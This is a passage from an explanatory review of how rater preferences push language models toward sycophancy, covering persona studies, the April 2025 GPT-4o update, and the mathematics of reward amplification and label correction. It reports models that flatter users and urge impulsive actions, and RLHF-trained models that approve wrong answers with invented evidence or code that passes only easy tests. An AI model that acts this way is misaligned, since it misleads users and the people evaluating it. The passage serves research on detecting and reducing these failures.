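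*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one that put accuracy first, a baseline with no special instructions, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a simulated user pushed repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

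Another 200 people then each talked with one of the four personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It also scored lower for respectfulness than any other persona. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

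Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy–approval gap. But they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one. Their instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so users may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

The two studies' results fit a dislike of being contradicted better than a desire for flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings to an assistant that condemned them, and Naveed and Fain's gave lower ratings to one that argued with them, while extra flattery did not measurably raise ratings. Arena's voters also avoided unwarranted challenges more strongly than they sought unwarranted agreement. But the baseline persona was already agreeable, so users may have had as much agreement as they wanted.

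### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

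User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. A small group of users tried it before release and seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

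The episode is the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used assistant, but it doesn't show how large the contribution was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. Users also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer instead of choosing between two. A user who believes that her savings will double in 17 years, and sees only an answer that agrees, has no reason to suspect a mistake. A second answer that gave 12 years would at least have alerted her to the disagreement.

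### When agreement is likely to win

Raters seem more likely to choose a sycophantic answer when they can't easily check it. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, did worse on harder misconceptions. In Xing's terms, their attention multiplier was low, so a persuasive style or friendly tone could determine which answer they chose.

A rater who shares the user's belief may also choose the agreeing answer because she thinks it is correct. The misconception experiment can't separate this explanation from difficulty in checking. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true, as a rough guide to how likely a person would be to believe it. The hardest claims were therefore also the ones the crowdworkers were most likely to believe. Asking raters what they believe before they see the answers would separate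 the two explanations.

Agreement can also strengthen a belief without adding any evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. People stated a guess, and a chatbot then showed them further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guesses "increases by two" and sees 8, 10, 12, the example fits both her guess and the true rule. Of those who saw random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. A rater could likewise read an agreeing answer as independent confirmation and honestly label it the more accurate one.

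Raters may favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions. They have a stake in being right, and a correction may embarrass them. The large Arena margin on invalid moral claims fits this idea, as do Cheng and colleagues' ratings and the GPT-4o episode. But it is still a conjecture, because Arena differs from Community Alignment in its prompts, models and voters, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor OpenAI compared users with outsiders.

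A direct test would show the same two answers to the user who asked the question and to a stranger. If 55% of users and 45% of strangers chose the sycophantic answer, about 400 judgments from each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The strangers should have the same access to facts as the users, or the experiment could not separate the effect of personal stake from that of knowledge.

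The instructions given to raters may matter too, though the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues asked only which answer was better. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers looked for the more helpful answer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people in Community Alignment may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. None of these studies varied the instructions for the same answers. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on the reward model, whose choices became less sycophantic when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation.

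Asking raters to reward objectivity may do less to stop them favouring agreeable answers than a developer hopes. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants described the assistant that took their side as "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. Asking raters to check the user's claim before choosing gives them a definite task, and developers could also give them time and permission to look things up.

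### An audit that separates the two kinds of agreement

A developer can test its own labels by selecting pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, then splitting them by whether the user was right. The overall share won by agreeing answers is a poor measure of bias because it also depends on how often the user was right. If the user was right in 800 pairs and wrong in 200, raters who always chose the correct answer would favour the agreeing one 80% of the time.

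| Dataset | Agreeing answer wins when the claim is valid | Agreeing answer wins when the claim is invalid | Agreeing answer wins overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raters often check the claim | 75% | 45% | 69% |
| Raters rarely check the claim | 70% | 65% | 69% |

The totals are identical, but raters who rarely check choose the wrong answer for nearly two-thirds of the invalid claims. The developer can estimate how much of each result comes from a lean towards agreement. Let c be the pull of the correct answer and b the pull of the agreeing one, both in log-odds. When the claim is valid, the same answer benefits from both pulls. When it is invalid, they oppose each other:

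$$\ell_{\text{valid}}=b+c,\qquad \ell_{\text{invalid}}=b-c$$

Here ℓ is the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Adding the equations and halving gives b, and subtracting and halving gives c. For raters who often check, the log-odds are 1.10 and −0.20, so b is 0.45 and c is 0.65. For those who rarely check, they are 0.85 and 0.62, so b is 0.73 and c is 0.11. Even the more careful raters lean towards agreement. They choose the correct answer 75% of the time when the user is right and 55% when the user is wrong. Without that lean, they would choose it 66% of the time in both cases.

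Whoever judges the claims should rely on reliable sources rather than the two answers, and should not see which answer won. An AI grader can cheaply flag claims that may be invalid, but people need to check them. They should also check a random sample of the claims it calls valid, to find falsehoods it missed. With 200 invalid claims, the standard error on the share of comparisons won by the agreeing answer is 3.5 percentage points, and reducing it to two points takes about 600 claims. Contested and unverifiable claims belong in separate groups, since a rater who prefers the agreeing answer in those cases isn't necessarily making a mistake.

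Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend also splitting the data by the user's openness and the subject of the claim, then rebalancing it before training. A developer could also record whether the rater asked the question and whether she could look up the answer.

The calculation assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good and that raters give correctness the same weight whether it contradicts the user or supports her. Real corrections may be longer or blunter than agreement, which would distort b. To reduce this problem, the developer can write two versions of a prompt, one in which the user thinks her savings will double in 12 years and one in which she thinks it will take 17. Raters then choose between the same two neutral explanations, one for each figure. If 85% choose the explanation for 12 years when the user believes that figure, but only 65% do when she believes 17, the 20-point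 difference comes from agreement with the user, because only her belief has changed.

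## Testing whether raters favoured confident, long or polished answers

An answer that calculates a fund's return but leaves out the fee can still sound confident, run long and be neatly laid out. A rater who doesn't redo the calculation may choose it for those features. But confidence, detail and clear layout often accompany good content, so a developer who finds that such answers won more often still has to work out whether raters chose them for their presentation or their content.

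### Hedges and emphatic certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges ("I think it's") and emphatic phrases ("I'm certain it's") in four preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. About 47% of the hedged texts and 48% of the emphatic ones therefore won their comparison.

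In paired comparisons, raters chose both hedges and emphatic phrases about 9% less often than plain statements. They also chose hedges 8% less often than emphatic phrases. Raters therefore disfavoured uncertainty, but they preferred plain statements to emphatic certainty.

An experiment in the same paper suggests why. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on both emphatic and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged ones only about 10%. A plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" doesn't make people more likely to rely on it, but adding "maybe" makes them much less likely to.

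Hedged answers may also lose because they are less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, 53% of the answers with emphatic phrases were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If answers in preference data follow the same pattern, a rater who checked every fact would still reject hedged answers more often, and the counts don't adjust for this. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so it may not record people's choices.

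Measuring the effect of hedging on its own requires keeping the answer's content the same. This is easy to do with a reward model, which can score any text. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer in a benchmark and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was bad.

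That is a flaw in the reward models, but it isn't direct evidence about people, because nobody asked people to compare the copies. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores. The reward models were therefore scoring a kind of text that raters had hardly ever labelled, and may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a good mark.

AI judges are no better as stand-ins for raters, since their ratings don't consistently favour either confident or hedged answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), all seven models tested scored hedged interview answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident versions. But in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where GPT-4V had rated answers about images, the higher-rated answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones,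 although their lengths were similar.

### How assertive wording hides errors

Emphatic wording may mislead raters even if they don't enjoy it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and a separate group rated its overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

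The crowdworkers missed some false statements, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, though the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious texts. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

For ordinary answers, Hosking and colleagues also found that a refusal to answer lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error did. Noticing a refusal takes much less effort than finding a false statement.

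However, the hidden instructions could change an answer's content as well as its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious condition responded that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The researchers' labels are also an imperfect standard because the people who made them knew what the experiment was about.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Critical or Compliant?*. They started with AI-written explanations of moral judgments about pictures and short texts. They left some sound and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the rest. Then they added words such as "perhaps" to some and "definitely" to others. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they would trust the system.

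| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Unchanged | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people report fewer errors but had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. The second result fits the preference datasets, in which answers got no extra votes for emphasis. Emphasis can still help a bad answer if it stops raters from looking for the mistake.

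The drop in the table may overstate that danger. On average, people reported an error in 58% of the explanations that had one. All three figures in the table are lower, so they seem to include the explanations without errors, where 15.5% of people still reported one. Some of the drop could therefore be a general reluctance to report errors, including ones that aren't there.

The type of error affected whether people reported it more than the tone did. People reported 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. Nothing on the page draws attention to an omission, such as leaving out the fund's fee. People who missed a planted error trusted the explanation almost as much as others trusted a sound one (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who reported the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, so raters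 who only have to say which answer is better might well notice fewer.

### Wrong answers that people approved after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct decisions.

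For the reading task, the reward came from a reward model trained either on earlier judgments of such arguments or on Arena votes. For programs, the reward came from passing two easy tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
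| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the reading or programming task, yet people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterwards. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried.

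The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of that in the three minutes allowed, so most people had to judge the argument without having read the full passage. In one condition, they did worse than chance.

Later work has seriously weakened the claim about RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The assistant therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passage, so it had no basis for judging correctness and could reward little besides persuasive argument.

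Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy again stayed close to chance. Wen's team replied that they had left information out deliberately, because real raters can't check long texts either. That is a fair description of many raters, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

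Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human part of the study, so their challenge does not overturn those results. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues' figures are still good evidence that people in a hurry approve many wrong answers when the argument is persuasive, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

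### Matched rewriting

Raters often prefer long answers, but long answers also tend to contain more information. To find out whether raters favour the length or the information, a developer can rewrite an answer so that only its length changes.

Suppose a short answer to the savings question correctly says that, after the fee, the money will double in 18 years. A long answer gives the same figure and explains the calculation, and 70% of raters prefer it. The developer then writes a third version by padding the short answer to the length of the long one without adding information. The table shows two possible results.

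| Comparison | Raters who dislike padding | Raters swayed by length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long answer against short | 70% | 70% |
| Padded answer against short | 40% | 65% |
| Long answer against padded (predicted) | 78% | 56% |

The long answer leads the short one by 0.85 log-odds in both columns. If the padded answer wins only 40% of votes against the short one, padding lowers its log-odds by 0.41, so the explanation must add 0.85 + 0.41 = 1.26. If the padded answer wins 65%, length alone adds 0.62 and the explanation only 0.23. Having raters compare the long and padded answers directly, as in the last row, checks this calculation. If the result is far from the prediction, the effects of length and explanation don't simply add up.

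Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran tests of this kind with human raters. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, to use more jargon or to look more structured, and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote each result in the opposite direction, and raters compared the two rewrites, so any quirks of GPT-4o's prose appeared in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

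Among pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the longer version in 30 of 89 (33.7%) and the version with more jargon in 19 of 91 (20.9%), both well below an even split. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time. A reward model's preference for longer answers is therefore not proof that raters share it.

With lists, by contrast, people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models, which did so 89.5% of the time. There is some doubt about this result because the published prompt for undoing the added structure contains instructions to remove flattery instead. This may be a misprint, but if the team used that prompt with GPT-4o, the two versions were badly matched.

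The figures for jargon show that ordinary data can mislead. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, yet people disliked jargon that GPT-4o had added for no reason. Good answers to technical questions often need technical terms, so the answers with jargon probably won partly because they were better. The two sets of data also had different prompts and raters, which may explain part of the gap.

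These raters had reason to be careful, since they were instructed to pay close attention and had to justify every choice in writing. A tired rater who skims might still take length as a sign of effort. The longer versions were also padded on purpose, so the result isn't evidence against answers that are long because they contain more content.

There is less evidence on whether an answer's opening words sway raters. Termignon and colleagues list "prefix bias", an excessive influence of the first part of an answer, among the problems that could affect votes on their French site, but the study they cite for it tested reward models rather than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattering rewrites come closer to a human test, since their published example opens by praising the user's question. People chose the flattering versions about half the time, and AI judges chose them about 75–85% of the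 time. But those rewrites changed the tone of the whole answer, whereas a direct test would change only the first sentence.

### Style corrections on voting sites

A voting site can't rewrite every answer its visitors have seen, so it estimates the effect of style from the votes. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=s_A-s_B+\gamma x$$

where P is the chance that model A's answer wins, s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, x is how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the weight of length. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.41, and the extra length of its answers accounts for 0.30 of that. At equal length, its lead would be 0.11, or about 53% of the vote.

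Arena began correcting its rankings for style in 2024. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Correcting for length and for markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, changed the ranking. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounded. A newer voting site, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, corrects for length, markdown and loading time. Loading time could affect votes because, as Termignon and colleagues point out, a fast answer may seem more reliable. They add that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

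*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an AI judge by predicting which answer it would prefer if both were the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking came from people's votes, so the judge had probably favoured long answers more than people did.

None of these regressions can distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers win because they explain more, γ includes the value of the explanation, and the correction removes that value too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers might also be better. A corrected ranking therefore estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same style, which is not necessarily a fairer measure of how useful they are.

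### When polish deserves to win

A reasonable objection is that clear, complete answers should win. A list can make six steps easier to follow, and an explanation can justify an extra paragraph. Even confidence and complex language carry some information about accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, texts written in more complex language contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count, and Zhou and colleagues' hedged answers were wrong more often. Raters therefore have some reason to use these cues, and a developer who removed every advantage of style would make the assistant worse.

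The objection is weaker when raters favour polish over accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and AI models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than ones that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Few users who needed the facts would knowingly make that choice.

To find out whether raters are knowingly trading accuracy for polish, a developer can again show some of them the fee calculation. If a polished answer that omits the fee still gets the same share of votes, raters care more about presentation than about the fee. The developer may disagree with that preference, but getting raters to check answers better won't change it.

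Hedges need a different test because they are useful when an answer is doubtful but a nuisance otherwise. A developer could write a hedged and a plain version of 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong. Ideally, raters would choose the plain version of the right answers and the hedged version of the wrong ones. If they choose the plain version 60% of the time in both halves, a model trained on their labels learns to stop hedging, even when its answer is doubtful.

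### Helping raters find errors

There is little good evidence on how much giving raters more time helps. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers, so people can find them. But those groups also had no persuasive argument for a wrong answer in front of them, so comparing them with the raters is unfair. Slightly more time did not help the students, who made more mistakes on programs from the trained model even though they spent 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the model before training, and wrote slightly more tests. Park and colleagues found that leaving out the fastest respondents hardly changed how often people detected errors.

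The value of expertise is also hard to isolate. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they had designed the list of errors themselves. The students in Wen and colleagues' study all knew Python and still approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs.

Wu and Aji found that asking for separate judgments of accuracy and style improved AI judges, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowdworkers. One of Hosking and colleagues' checks suggests that this is because a bad impression of the whole answer affects crowdworkers' separate marks. They showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

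Feedback helped people judge when to rely on an AI in a simple game. Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to rely on each of 50 answers about capital cities and told them after each one whether they had decided well. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, people relied on hedged answers 7% of the time in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. Their reliance on emphatic answers rose from 94% to 99%.

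The same training can go wrong, as it did in another version where five of the first 20 answers were confident and false. People scored 76% during those rounds and only 86% on the later ones, although the AI's wording was reliable by then. They also began to trust hedged answers more often, even though these were always wrong. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the analysis dropped the weakest fifth of participants. A rater who compares many models would have an even harder time, since a hedge from one may mean less than a hedge from another.

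Raters could also use sources, or critiques in which an AI model points out possible mistakes. A source would have helped little in the reading task, where people had the passage but no time to read it. Critiques could save time by showing raters where to look. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried such methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

Park and colleagues measured how well AI models find errors without human help. Like people, the models were worse at finding omissions than contradictions, catching 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. The wording of the request greatly affected how many omissions they found.

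| Request to the AI checker | Omissions found | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for each type of error on a list | 79% | 20% |
| Look for omissions in particular | 90% | 50% |

Suppose 20 of every 100 answers leave something out and the other 80 are sound. With the list, the checker would find about 16 of the omissions and wrongly flag 16 sound answers. With the request about omissions, it would find 18 and wrongly flag 40. A rater who investigated every flag would then spend much more time to catch two more omissions, and one who trusted the checker would mark down half of the sound answers. Running the checker repeatedly would not help much either. In a separate test, five runs together found only 42% of the omissions.

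A trial of such help therefore has to include sound answers as well as faulty ones, and randomly assign raters to work with or without it. Suppose raters catch 50% of errors unaided and 75% with critiques, but the share of sound answers they wrongly flag rises from 15% to 30%. If one answer in five contains an error, the share of correct verdicts falls from 78% to 71%. The critiques would improve the labels only if errors were much more common, or if missing an error did much more harm than rejecting a good answer.

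## Training on the labels: how a small bias grows and how to correct it

Some bias will survive any check on raters, and its effect on the assistant depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out when a slight bias in the labels towards agreeable answers becomes a strong habit of agreeing in the assistant.

### How training multiplies a habit

Training for high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a known ideal result, which real training only approximates. It changes the probability of each answer to

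$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where π₀ is the probability under the starting model, r is the score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength β is one divided by the weight of the drift penalty, so a weaker penalty means a higher β.

Suppose a user wrongly believes her savings will double in 17 years, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree with her. Each agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than each correcting one, which under Bradley–Terry means 62% of raters prefer it. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. The odds go from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the trained assistant agrees 54% of the time. If only 1% of the answers had agreed at the start, the same multiplier would have raised the share to 2.7%.

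| Optimisation strength (β) | Agreement after training, from 1% | Agreement after training, from 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.6% | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 54% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 76% |
| 8 | 36% | 96% |

The labels are the same in every row. An assistant that started at 50% and trained at β = 1 would agree 62% of the time, matching the raters' votes. At higher strengths it agrees much more often than that, because training rewards high scores rather than matching how people voted.

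When few of a model's answers agree with the user, training increases that share only slightly at first. For small β, the increase is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the score gap, where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. So if a model already knows how compound interest works and rarely agrees with a user who gets it wrong, its agreement will grow little at first.

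Scores usually vary within each kind of answer, so the general rule uses averages:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here p′ is the share of agreeing answers after training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Agreement spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. Because the exponential gives most weight to the top scores, this in effect happens when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

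Two datasets in which agreeing answers win equally often can therefore train very different assistants. In the audit example, agreeing answers won 69% of comparisons in both datasets, but raters who often checked claims chose the agreeing answer for 45% of the false ones, while raters who rarely checked chose it for 65%. If the reward model learns to score false claims separately, training at β = 2 lowers agreement with false claims from 30% to 22% on labels from the raters who often checked, and raises it from 30% to 60% on labels from those who rarely did.

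### Which labels make agreement score higher

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarise these comparisons by their average log-odds:

$$B=\text{average of }\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1-P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}$$

If giving each answer a single score can reproduce the raters' votes, B is the average score of answers that agree with the user minus the average score of answers that correct them. If B is positive on prompts that contain a false belief, weak training will increase sycophancy.

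The win rate can give the wrong sign. Suppose all corrections score zero, and nine in ten agreeing answers beat them with 60% of the vote. The rest agree with the user and then add something absurd, such as advice to borrow against the money she will have in 17 years, and win only 1% of the vote. Agreeing answers take 54% of all votes, but

$$B = 0.9\times0.405-0.1\times4.595=-0.095$$

One heavy defeat outweighs nine narrow wins because log-odds fall without limit as a vote share approaches zero. To fit a 1% share, the reward model has to score the absurd answers very low, which lowers the average score for agreement.

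That low average does almost nothing to prevent agreement from rising, though. Agreement falls very slightly while β is below about 0.1. Harder training makes the absurd answers extremely rare and the mildly popular ones more common, so agreement rises from 30% to 46% by β = 2.

The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues describe a case where every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very high. If one correction in 20 scores 5, agreement rises from 30% to 33% at β = 0.3 but falls to 12% at β = 1. A developer who compares only average scores, or tests only a lightly trained model, could misjudge either case. It is safer to calculate m₁ and m₀ at the strength planned for the final training, or to test the assistant at several strengths.

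When no single set of scores fits the votes, a positive B does not guarantee that agreement scores higher. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of votes on four answers in which B is +0.32 but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough B guarantees a higher score for agreement despite some misfit. For example, if all the vote shares, actual and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fit misses by two percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 is enough.

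This bias favours whatever opinion the user holds. Raters may prefer an answer that says a tax is too high when the user thinks so, and one that says it is too low when the user thinks that. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate therefore won't remove the bias.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from an existing sycophancy test built on trivia questions and common misconceptions. In some, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

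The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models therefore gave corrective answers the higher average score on most prompts, where light training on their scores should make an assistant less sycophantic.

The result depends on answers written to follow instructions. An instruction to support the user may also make the text warmer or more assertive, and the experiment did not control for length or tone, so some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for that style. At least one prompt asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, so it contained no false belief to correct.

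These results also measure reward models, not raters. A small reward model may miss an error that the people who labelled its training data would have caught, so a higher score for agreement doesn't prove that raters preferred it. Companies' large private reward models could behave differently.

To test whether the score gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-N, selects for high scores without changing the model. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with the user, but 50% of the top-scoring tenth do. With four answers to choose from, the chosen answer comes from the top tenth 34% of the time, and agreement rises to 35%. With 16, it comes from the top tenth 81% of the time, and agreement reaches 46%.

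As predicted, sycophancy rose with N where supportive answers had scored higher and fell where corrections had. The test is less demanding than it looks, because the same reward model measured the gap in scores and selected the answers. Still, the prediction held even though the gap was measured on answers one model was told to write as supportive or corrective, and the behaviour on answers a second model wrote without such instructions. A version of that second model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell how general that is.

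### Reweighting and removing labels

When most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting to correct this. They have not tested it, but a calculation shows what it could achieve.

In the audit example, 800 users were right and 200 were wrong. Giving the two groups equal total weight changes the agreeing answer's overall win rate.

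| Raters | Agreeing answer wins, original → reweighted | Agreement after training at β = 2, original → reweighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Often check the claim | 69% → 60% | 68% → 49% |
| Rarely check the claim | 69% → 67.5% | 68% → 65% |

Both assistants start at 30% agreement. Reweighting removes the part of the bias towards agreement that comes from users usually being right. It helps a good deal when raters check claims, but does little when they favour agreement whether or not the user is right.

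Reweighting also makes some mistakes more harmful. Each of the 200 pairs with a false claim now counts four times as much as a pair with a true one, so a mistake about whether the user was right does four times the damage. A developer could go further and give the pairs with false claims five-sixths of the weight, which would bring the careful raters' overall share down to 50%. But a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones would then give no credit for agreeing with a user who is right.

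Removing suspect labels is riskier. Liu and colleagues list filtering among the common remedies for noisy preference data, alongside changes to the training loss. One method drops the labels that a trained reward model finds most surprising. If errors are random, these labels are more likely than the rest to be mistakes. But if 52% of raters chose a friendly but wrong answer, the surprising labels are the 48% that were right. Dropping raters who disagree with other raters has the same weakness.

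### Losses that tolerate noise

Another approach, label smoothing, keeps every label but treats each choice as slightly uncertain, for example by replacing a 1 with 0.9 and a 0 with 0.1. If 48% of labels favour the correct answer, the share the reward model learns from becomes 48.4%. Smoothing brings every score gap closer to zero, which also weakens the amplification in later training. But it shrinks the reward for accuracy along with the reward for agreement, and an answer favoured by a minority of labels still has a share below half.

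A loss can also build in the coin-flip model of careless raters, with effort share e:

$$P(\text{label for A})=\frac{e}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}+\frac{1-e}{2}$$

In the second term, 1 − e is the share of coin flips, but the e in the exponential is the usual mathematical constant. Fitting this formula with the right effort share undoes the dilution and turns the 66% in the first savings example back into 70%.

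The same correction fails if the careless fifth of the labels all went to the friendlier answer, which cut the correct answer's share from 60% to 48% in the earlier example. Treating the stray labels as coin flips gives

$$\frac{0.48-0.10}{0.8}=0.475$$

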